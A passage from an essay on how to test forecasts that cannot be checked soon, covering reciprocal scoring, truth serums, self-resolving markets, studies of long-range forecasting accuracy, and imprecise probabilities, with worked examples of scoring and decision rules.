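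The method assumes that someone who foresees the small events also understands how they relate to the large one. Suppose two forecasters predict every clash equally well, but one thinks the chance of war is 5% and the other thinks it is 40%. They get the same score because the test, like Tetlock's clusters of questions about China, doesn't measure how well they understand the link between the small events and the large one.

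### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, score forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask both groups the same question. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close her answer is to the other group's median.

She can't see the other group's answers, but she knows its members are skilled and expects them to work hard. Her best guess at their answers is whatever careful research supports, so she has a reason to do the research. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on when they try to match one another without talking.

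But people can also agree because they share a mistake. Suppose two groups of three estimate the chance that a volcanic eruption will ruin a year's harvests before 2100. The first group says 5%, 10% and 12%, and the second says 8%, 10% and 40%. Both medians are 10%. If each person's penalty is the squared distance between their estimate and the other group's median, the two people who said 10% get the lowest possible penalty, 0. The person who said 40% gets 0.3² = 0.09, the highest of the six.

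Now suppose the true chance is 40%. The other five all used the same historical record, which leaves out most large eruptions, and only the person who finished last noticed the gap. If she says 40% and gets a Brier score based on the real outcome, her expected score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, better than the 0.33 expected for those who said 10%. Under reciprocal scoring, if she suspects the others missed the problem, she does better by saying 10% too.

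Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may hold back evidence that the other group lacks, so they recommend large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the calculation depends on independence, and 50 people who consult the same faulty record of eruptions will all miss the same ones.

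The groups could also settle on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by giving a different answer from the others. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the modelling, only the careful answer remains stable. This is one reason to recruit people with reputations to protect. The researchers also suggest keeping team membership anonymous to stop friends on opposite teams from coordinating.

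Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third received prizes at random. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, so the first two were about equally accurate. On another measure, which used five percentiles of each forecast, the second group did slightly but significantly worse than the first.

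The study is good evidence that people are more careful when they expect to be compared with skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence about questions that never resolve, because its 17 superforecasters were competing for accuracy on questions that resolved within weeks. In a fully reciprocal contest, each panel would be trying to match the other, and no prize would depend on accuracy.

The second study was closer to real use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated US Covid-19 deaths with no new policy and under 13 policies or policy packages. The researchers told them to assume that each policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. Otherwise, the forecasts could have mixed a policy's effect with evidence about the epidemic, as in the Ocasio-Cortez example.

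The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the largest benefit, more than 40,000 lives saved, from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Later research partly supported their ranking. The teams had expected little benefit from banning large gatherings, for example, and researchers found little, but the evidence for stay-at-home orders, the teams' favourite single policy, was weak.

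Their baseline forecasts, which did resolve, were much too low. The combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 figure was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they had not ruled it out, but these errors could not be seen from the teams' close agreement about policies. Both teams could read the same published models and news reports, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between teams with separate sources.

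The same problem could be worse with AI systems. Models trained on mostly the same text are likely to share some mistakes, and two copies of one model could agree almost perfectly on a subject on which both are unreliable.

### Truth serums and self-resolving markets

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose a group predicts that 20% of its members will call a painting a forgery, and 30% do. Those who said "forgery" earn ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who said "genuine" earn ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of others' answers.

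The method works if people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the painting is a forgery then expects more people to share that view than the rest of the group expects. She therefore expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common and to earn the reward. The proof also assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.

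Bayesian truth serum rewards sincerity. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which it made people more honest in online surveys. An answer that is more common than people predicted is sometimes also correct, because people who know an obscure fact often know that most others don't. But a group can sincerely hold a false belief, so the serum could help find out what a hundred philosophers really think about pigs without showing whether they are right.

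Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecaster as the stand-in for the truth. After each report, their market ends with some probability. It then pays all but a few participants according to how close they came to the final prediction. If a participant reports p and the final prediction is r, the payment follows

r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p),

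which is the log score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, and with r in place of the outcome.

Suppose a trader's credence is 60%, and she thinks later traders will learn something that moves the final prediction to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The average of those is 60%, so if she reports p, her expected payment is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is highest when p is 60%. Reporting her credence is also best in other cases where the final forecaster will know everything she knows and more, and will reason well, because she can't expect the final prediction to be higher or lower on average than her own credence.

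The market therefore works only if the final forecaster is better informed than the earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable for a question about a company's hidden debts, because evidence may emerge while the market is open. For a question about 2100, later traders may add only more opinions. If a mistaken idea becomes popular, the market will pay the traders who predicted its popularity.

### Later panels and fixed AI evaluators

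Prelec's suggestion about Russia, that forecasters predict the verdict of a later expert panel, suits vague questions best. It assumes that the panel will know more than people do now and will judge fairly. For ethical questions, it tests how well forecasters predict the panel's opinion rather than how well they judge what is right. If a good forecaster in 1750 had been asked what a panel of colonial judges would say about slavery in 1760, she would probably have predicted, correctly, that they would approve of it, whatever she thought of slavery herself.

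An AI system could replace the panel. The organisers would choose a specific system in advance, keep it unchanged, and have it read the evidence and give a verdict on the resolution date. The question "Will people consider this project a failure?" then becomes "Will this system call the project a failure, averaged over 20 runs?" Forecasters can test beforehand how the system would rule on invented news reports, which they can't do with a panel whose members nobody has chosen yet. The system would also be cheap enough to use on thousands of questions.

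Relying on an AI evaluator to resolve questions assumes that its verdicts match what the question's author meant, even in circumstances nobody anticipated. A system frozen in 2026 might misunderstand events in 2040. Forecasters could also learn its quirks, and anyone with money at stake could publish reports written to sway it. If a developer trained a forecaster to predict an evaluator built from a similar model, the training would reward mistakes the two had in common. The organisers could measure the evaluator's error rate on questions with known answers, but not on questions of ethics.

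### Old data and simulated worlds

Developers can also avoid a long wait by having models forecast events that have already happened. Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, suggests training models only on text from before a certain date. A model trained only on text written up to 1990 could forecast events in 2020, and its developers could score the forecasts the same day. He also imagines training models on text in chronological order, with forecasting questions along the way, to give them a huge amount of practice.

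Testing a model whose knowledge stops at 1990 on later events provides real long-range outcomes, but applying the results to current forecasts assumes that methods that worked from 1990 will work from now. Later knowledge is also hard to keep out, as the failures of date filters showed. Even a model with no later knowledge would have only one history to forecast. The break-up of the Soviet Union, China's growth and the internet affected so many events between 1990 and 2020 that thousands of questions about the period would provide far fewer independent tests. The developers also know what happened, so they may keep adjusting their methods until the model appears to predict it.

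Simulated worlds help to test probability forecasts because, unlike real history, they can be rerun. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, note that nobody will ever know whether the annual risk of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of getting through all 25 years without one. Organisers can run a simulated battlefield or financial market thousands of times from the same starting point and compare a forecast with how often the event happens.

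To forecast events in a simulation, a forecaster needs to understand the simulator, which resembles the world only as far as its designers understood the world. The strategy games that Merrill and colleagues used were useful for showing how models handle sudden reversals of growth, but no number of games would reveal the chance of a war between real countries.

### How well people have forecast decades ahead

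For distant outcomes, we can also look at old forecasts whose dates have passed. *How feasible is long range forecasting* explains that we can learn little from most of them because the forecasters rarely stated probabilities, had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and usually left no baseline for comparison.

The 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues is a small exception. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, they estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to officially declare that it had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock counted people as experts in a subject if it was an important part of their professional work. The table gives the forecasters' Brier scores. "Constant forecast" means always giving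 the share of events that happened as the probability.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: constant forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: constant forecast | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

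Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% in cases where a country went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% in the others. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference, but both groups beat the constant forecast despite taking only about a minute per country.

The study shows that some people could forecast some things 25 years ahead, which strong sceptics had thought impossible. It doesn't show how common such skill is. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on three countries. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance.

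The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave lower probabilities than the others for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and 25 years (11% against 18%), so they scored better when no such attack happened. But the two groups nearly agreed for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing who forecast better up to 2022 doesn't help anyone choose a forecast for 2097. A single use of a nuclear weapon before 2007 would also have reversed the 10-year ranking, giving the experts a Brier score of 0.85 on that question against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better).

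### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, in which forecasters had to explain their probabilities and try to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk* (2025). The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in a particular threat such as AI or nuclear war. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams over about four months and updated their answers. Because many questions wouldn't resolve for decades, the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts.

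| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two sides argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but neither changed the other's views much. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range tournament forecasts like these resemble opinion polls more than predictions.

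The disagreement is a serious problem for reciprocal scoring because the organisers have to choose which group's median to score against. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% gets a perfect score against the superforecasters' median. Against the specialists' median of 6%, her penalty is only 0.05² = 0.0025. Squared distance therefore gives very little weight to a sixfold disagreement that could determine how much a government spends on prevention.

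As with nuclear war, the groups' track records gave no reason to prefer either answer. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the groups. Both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The specialists were less wrong about this, but across the participants, short-range accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-range risk.

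### Do habits learned on short questions carry over?

If none of the substitutes is reliable on its own, that leaves Finnveden's hope that reasoning habits learned on questions with known answers will carry over to the rest. Some habits, such as looking for evidence against one's own view, don't seem to depend on how far ahead one is forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that ignoring a forecaster's record altogether would require certainty that it contains no information about the future.

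There is some evidence for this over years or decades. In their study, the nuclear experts started out more accurate, and their accuracy declined more slowly. The researchers fitted curves to the results and extended them to 100 years, where the experts still beat a forecaster who always says 50%. That is a low bar for rare events, since saying 0% for every country would have scored 0.12 over the first 25 years, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). Extending the curves also requires assuming that errors will keep growing as smoothly as they did between 5 and 25 years.

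Some habits that improve forecasts on short-term questions make forecasts on long-term ones worse. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month. A forecaster who has learned that things usually stay the same will do well on monthly questions by giving the event a very low probability. But the chance that it happens at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁴⁰, or about 99%. A record on short-term questions shows little about whether the forecaster adjusts for longer periods. No one has tested whether the methods for selecting and training superforecasters work for forecasting catastrophes, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged in 2022.

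Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a more modest case in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, arguing that even if better methods improve forecasts only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. That seems right, and it is a good reason to improve short-range forecasts whether or not the skill transfers to longer-range ones.

The claim that forecasting skill transfers to philosophy is harder to defend, because some forecasting habits can't be applied there. A forecaster can look up how often ceasefires fail, but she has no list of settled moral questions from which to calculate how often a view like hers is correct. In the most promising version of Finnveden's idea, developers could use questions with known answers to find out which kinds of argument persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. A system that could recognise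 those arguments might also warn people about them in ethical debates.

But a kind of argument that misleads in one subject may be sound in another. In Finnveden's example, the lesson from forecasting was to distrust analogies, which are among the main tools of ethics. People often argue by analogy that a pig's pain should count for no less than that of a human infant with similar mental abilities. A system that had learned from forecasting wars and elections to distrust analogies would give this argument little weight, and no outcome would ever show whether that was a mistake.

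Researchers could partly test whether better reasoning carries over between subjects by withholding the answers for an entire subject. They could develop a system's reasoning on elections and economics, then see whether it also improved on epidemics or on historical disputes that new documents have since settled. If it didn't, there would be little reason to expect it to improve on ethics. If it did, the case for transfer would be stronger, but only for subjects where someone could check the answers.

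## When a single probability may be the wrong answer

Every test described so far requires the forecaster to answer each question with definite numbers, but sometimes the evidence gives no good reason to choose one number over another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who stops you in the street and pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. If you were asked how likely the next object is to be more toothpaste, you could say 18%, 54% or 91%, but you would struggle to defend any of these against the other two.

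One alternative is an *imprecise credence*, a belief represented by a set or range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%. Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly reasonable person would ever have one. If so, a test that accepts only single numbers misses part of good judgment.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can calculate probabilities or estimate them from records, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer can count how many houses burn down each year, but someone launching a new kind of product has no comparable record. John Maynard Keynes similarly wrote in 1937 that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

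Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 how this can affect people's choices. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second contains 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. No single credence explains both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

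In these examples we can list the possible outcomes. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that for many important decisions we can't, so we should answer the question "What is going on here?" before using probabilities. The term *deep uncertainty* covers both cases where nobody can justify a list of outcomes and cases where the list is clear but the probabilities are not. A range of probabilities helps only in the second kind of case.

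### What vagueness costs

Some decisions require a view about whether a probability is above a threshold, but not a single number. Suppose sandbags are worth buying if the flood risk is above 2%. A household that puts the risk between 0.1% and 1.5% can decide against them without choosing a figure within that range. One argument for precision is that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one, so they might as well state it and let others challenge it. This is a good reason for the household to have a view about the 2% threshold, but by not buying sandbags it acts only as if the risk were below 2%, not as if it were any particular figure.

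Vague words can also mislead. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, among themselves, put the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs at about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

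Friedman and colleagues measured how much information such vagueness discards. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions in the IARPA tournaments, and rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band. With three bands, for low, medium and high confidence, a forecast of 72% becomes 83.3%. With two bands, for likely and unlikely, it becomes 75%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became on the average question:

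| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The official phrases, such as "even chance" for 45% to 55%, come from US intelligence guidelines. Their bands are narrower near 0% and 100%, so using them reduced the superforecasters' accuracy much less than using seven equal bands did.

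The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were so good. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but still a small penalty. On the median question, rounding to two bands made the superforecasters' scores 142% worse, a large loss but much less than 562%.

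Precision helped superforecasters most near the ends of the probability scale. With the scale divided into seven equal bands, rounding their forecasts between 43% and 56% made their scores only 1.8% worse on average, while rounding those below 15% or above 85% made their scores 86% worse.

Forecasters as a whole did not show this pattern. Rounding their most extreme forecasts made scores 3.4% worse on average, compared with 4.3% for the neighboring bands, but improved the score on the median question by 0.5%. Under the log score, that median improvement was 7.5%, probably because rounding made overconfident forecasts more cautious. A commenter in *Precision of sets of forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the value of rounding as a test of precision depends a lot on the scoring rule. The results for these extreme forecasts did depend a lot on the rule, but rounding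 worsened superforecasters' median scores under both rules in all seven bands.

Friedman and colleagues also found that distinctions finer than about 11 bands, each nine percentage points wide, made no detectable difference for the average superforecaster. More forecasts might have revealed finer skill, but the data don't show that even these forecasters could reliably tell 70% from 72%. Brief training and teamwork were linked to greater useful precision, while education and numeracy made little difference after the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

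The study is strong evidence against hiding a probability behind a vague phrase. It also supports a reply to Keynes, reported by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, that every event is unique in some way, so uniqueness alone can't rule out a useful probability. But the forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and IARPA had chosen questions with clear answers. Rounding also removes information the forecaster had, whereas someone who gives a range for the toothpaste because she has no more information isn't discarding any.

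### When evidence is too thin to fix a number

The philosopher James Joyce argues that someone with unspecific evidence should have an imprecise credence, meaning a range of probabilities instead of a single one, no matter how intelligent she is or how much time she has to think. The range should contain the probabilities that her evidence doesn't exclude, and its width roughly shows how unspecific the evidence is. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give an example in *Scoring imprecise credences*. An urn holds ten balls, and you have seen only three of them, all red. The probability of drawing a red ball is between 30% and 100%, but you have no evidence about where in that range it lies.

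Having little evidence doesn't always call for a range of probabilities. Elga asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. You know almost nothing about this, but 50% is clearly the right answer. The right set of probabilities also isn't always a continuous range. In another of Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's examples, you find a coin outside a factory whose coins each land heads either 25% or 75% of the time. Your set should contain 25% and 75% but not the values between them, because the factory makes no such coins.

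A single number can also hide how much evidence lies behind it. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and to a coin that nobody has tested. If both then land heads ten times in a row, she should hardly change her estimate for the tested coin. But if she had considered every possible bias of the untested coin equally likely, she should now give it a 92% chance of landing heads again.

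A defender of precise probabilities can also explain this, even though it seems to support ranges. The forecaster has a *second-order probability* for each coin, meaning a probability for each value that the coin's chance of heads might have. Nearly all of that probability falls on values close to 50% for the tested coin, while for the untested coin it is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Both average 50%, so 50% is the right forecast for a single toss of either coin. Friedman and colleagues defend rounding to a midpoint in the same way, pointing out that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, its expected value is the middle of the range.

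A precise forecaster can describe her ignorance without using a range, because her forecasts for the two coins differ once several tosses are involved. She would put the chance of ten heads in a row at about 0.1% with the tested coin and 9% with the untested one. Joyce's side can reply that the forecaster had no evidence for spreading her probability evenly over the untested coin's possible biases. If she had assumed that strangers' coins are usually close to fair, she would have given much less than 9%. Most people would accept some such assumption about coins, but it is harder to see what she should assume about the bag.

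### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection to ranges is about how someone would act on them. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. He offers two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

You know from the start that he will offer both, and you will learn nothing about H in between. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5.

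If your credence in H is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 40%. Every possible credence meets at least one of these conditions, so someone who has a single credence and cares only about expected money will never refuse both bets.

Now suppose your credence is the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%, so it seems reasonable to refuse each of them. But if you refuse both, you get nothing, when accepting both would have earned you $5 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both, and that a defender of ranges has to offer a rule that forbids it.

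He considers several rules and rejects them all:

- You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then you should pay up to $45, and not a cent more, for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. If the evidence is too thin to fix a probability, it is hard to see how it could fix a price.
- Refusing bet A could narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, so that you then accept bet B. But a choice is not evidence. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain.
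- You could plan the whole sequence, and accept bet B because you refused bet A. Elga replies that bet B has the same consequences whether or not you have refused bet A. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

Elga mentions some philosophers who think that a rational person should keep to a good plan even when breaking it would do no harm at the time. This debate may matter less in practice for an AI agent, because a developer could build it to choose a plan for both bets at the start and then follow it. Such an agent would never refuse both bets, because accepting both pays $5 more than refusing both, whether or not H is true.

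Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. One rule that allows this is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the bets for someone who follows maximin and knows that she will keep following it. These are the lowest expected values when she comes to bet B:

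| | Accept bet B | Refuse bet B |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| She refused bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

If she accepts bet A, she will accept bet B, and if she refuses A, she will refuse B. She can work this out in advance, so she is first choosing between $5 for certain and nothing. She therefore accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that maximin escapes his argument.

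But he points out that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. For example, suppose a friend tosses both coins and covers them, and you can take a bet that wins you $15 if the tested coin landed heads and loses you $10 if it landed tails. The tested coin has a 50% chance of heads, so the bet is worth $2.50. Your credence that the untested coin landed heads is the range from 10% to 90%. The friend offers to tell you whether the coins landed the same way up.

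If the coins landed the same way, your credence that the tested coin landed heads becomes 10% to 90%, the same as for the untested coin. If they landed differently, the range is still 10% to 90%, because heads on one means tails on the other. Either way, the bet's lowest expected value is now −$7.50, so under maximin you should refuse it. Since you can foresee this, you should also pay almost $2.50 to stop your friend from telling you. With a single credence, free information about a bet like this never lowers its expected value, because you can always make the same choice as before.

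The maximin reply works only if people can predict their own later choices, and Mahtani argues that someone with a range will bet in an unstable and unpredictable way. Mahtani thinks a defence of ranges may still be possible, but that it "does not come cheap". The dispute shows that an adviser who gives a range also needs a rule for acting on it, and that the popular rules have strange consequences, but it doesn't show that ranges are always irrational.

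### Why scores can't reward an honest range

The Brier score is *strictly proper* for single probabilities, meaning that only an honest report gets the best expected score. In 2012 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no scoring rule can be strictly proper for probability ranges if the score is a single number that varies continuously with the report.

A simple case illustrates the difficulty. Suppose we add a penalty for the report "20% to 80%" to the Brier score. The range is symmetrical, so the penalty should be the same whether or not the event happens. We can call it c. Reporting 50% costs 0.25 in either case, which leaves only three possibilities:

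- If c is more than 0.25, anyone who reports the range would do better by saying 50%, whatever happens.
- If c is less than 0.25, someone who knows that a coin is fair would get a better score by pretending to be unsure about it.
- If c is exactly 0.25, the range and 50% always score the same, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest report.

Each remaining option gives something up. Joyce would give up the requirement that accuracy be a single number. That may be reasonable in philosophy, but it would prevent testers from averaging scores and ranking systems in the usual way. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would keep the number for some purposes and drop what they call strict immodesty, the principle that a rational person must find only her own credence rational. They ask whether someone who gives rain a 90% chance must consider a neighbour irrational for saying 90.1%. Without this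 principle, a tie like the one above is acceptable. But a tie gives a forecaster no incentive to report a range honestly, and incentives are the main reason for using a proper score in a test.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, concludes that on plausible ways of measuring accuracy, anyone who thinks rational belief rests entirely on accuracy can't require people to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and has trouble even permitting it. If ranges are sometimes rational, then rational belief involves something besides accuracy, and a forecasting test won't measure it however carefully the organisers choose the score.

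If a range and a number are equally good, someone could also switch between them whenever she liked without learning anything new, which is odd. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, develop an alternative in which switching from a range to an arbitrary number can be rational, but switching from a number to a range without new evidence never is. If they are right, a user may reasonably press an AI system that gave a range to pick a number. But the system shouldn't retreat from 70% to "somewhere between 40% and 90%" just because the user sounded doubtful.

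*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) makes the most practical proposal for testers. A forecaster who has a range of probabilities in mind can't always tell which report is best, because different probabilities in the range favour different reports. The paper argues that the decision maker has to tell forecasters how to resolve such conflicts, for example whether to care most about the worst case. The score then depends on that decision maker's preferences, so a system that scores well for a cautious hospital may not score well for an investor.

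This dependence remains even if the tester demands a single number. Suppose a forecaster's range is 10% to 40%, and she wants to keep her worst expected Brier score as low as possible. If she reports p and the true probability is q, her expected score is p² + q(1 − 2p). For any p below 50%, this is worst when q is 40%, and reporting 40% then keeps it lowest. In general, a forecaster who follows this rule reports the number in her range that is closest to 50%. The tester can't tell her 40% from the 40% of someone with plenty of evidence for that number.

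### What a tester can ask for

**Ranges for quantities** are easy to score because we eventually observe the quantity. A forecaster might say there is an 80% chance of 300 to 500 hospital admissions, with a 10% chance of fewer and a 10% chance of more. A standard proper score for an 80% interval like this is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. If 520 people are admitted, the score is 200 + 10 × 20 = 400. The interval captures uncertainty about admissions, but not whether the forecaster had good evidence for the 80%.

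**Ranges for probabilities** are harder to check because nobody observes a probability. With hundreds of similar events, a tester can check whether the share that happened falls within the stated range. But a forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" is never wrong, so the tester must also decide how heavily to penalise wide ranges. Any such penalty has the problem that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane identified.

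A tester can properly score **second-order probabilities** by asking about several related events together. For the two coins, the tester could ask for the probability of each possible number of heads in ten tosses. Someone sure that a coin is fair gives nine heads a probability of about 1%, while someone who considers every bias equally likely gives it 9%. If nine heads come up, their log scores are 4.6 and 2.4 (lower is better), so the second forecaster does better. If five come up, the scores are 1.4 and 2.4, and the first does better. If asked about only one toss, both would have given heads a probability of 50%. A tester could use this method for a batch of drug trials or by-elections, but not for a one-off event such as a particular war.

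**Abstention** is simple to offer, but it shows which credences are near 50%, not which ones rest on thin evidence. Suppose a forecaster can skip a question and take a fixed Brier score of 0.16. If she honestly reports a credence of q, her expected score is q(1 − q), which is worse than 0.16 whenever q is between 20% and 80%. She should therefore skip the tested coin, which she understands perfectly, and answer a question on which she has a weak hunch of 85%.

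A tester can also offer an AI agent Elga's two bets. An agent that refuses both has given up a certain $5, so the tester doesn't have to wait to find out whether H is true. Passing shows only that the agent avoided this one mistake, since an agent with an absurd but precise credence would pass too.

### Plans that hold up across scenarios

When probabilities are too uncertain to use, a decision maker can compare plans directly. Imagine a coastal town that has to decide whether to build a sea wall. The table gives the total cost of building and flood damage, in millions of pounds, for three scenarios:

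| Plan | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 40 | 200 | 130 |
| Low wall, raised later if necessary | 20 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| High wall now | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A plan's regret in a given scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that scenario. For example, if the sea rises a lot, having no wall costs 200 and the high wall would have cost 70, so the regret of having no wall is 130.

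The town's choice depends on which rule it uses. Under maximin, it builds the high wall, which has the lowest worst-case cost. Under *maximax*, which compares only the plans' best cases, it builds no wall. Under *minimax regret*, it builds the low wall, because that plan's largest regret is the smallest. Under the *Hurwicz criterion*, it compares weighted averages of each plan's best and worst results. With equal weights, it again builds the low wall, at an average cost of 60. If the town has ranges of probabilities, it can apply these rules to the plans' expected costs.

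Johnson and colleagues suggest that Ron, their political consultant, may use a rule of thumb much like maximin, which is to avoid the worst-case scenario. They argue that such simple rules often work well because relying on a few relevant facts makes people less likely to mistake noise for a pattern than they would be with a complex analysis.

A tester can score a plan as soon as an AI system proposes it, by calculating the plan's largest regret over a fixed list of scenarios. The tester doesn't have to wait decades for an outcome, which might mislead anyway. If the sea rises only a little, the town that gambled on having no wall will look wisest. But the scores depend on which scenarios are on the list. If the tester leaves out the one in which the sea rises a lot, the largest regrets become 10, 20 and 70, and having no wall ranks first.

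The tester could instead ask the system to write the scenarios and check whether it includes some that experts consider important. Johnson and colleagues count considering diverse ways a situation might unfold among the skills of wise people. Like lists of forecasting questions, this check depends on the experts, so it can't give proper credit for a danger they have missed.

An ordinary forecasting test can measure one small part of this skill. The organisers can add "something else" to each list of possible outcomes and score its probability like any other. If a system gives "something else" an average of 2% over 200 questions, and that is the outcome in 18 of them (9%), the system was too confident that the lists were complete. A system that gives it an average of 9% has a better estimate of how often the lists omit the actual outcome, though it may be unable to predict what that outcome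 will be.

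## From probabilities to decisions, where values enter

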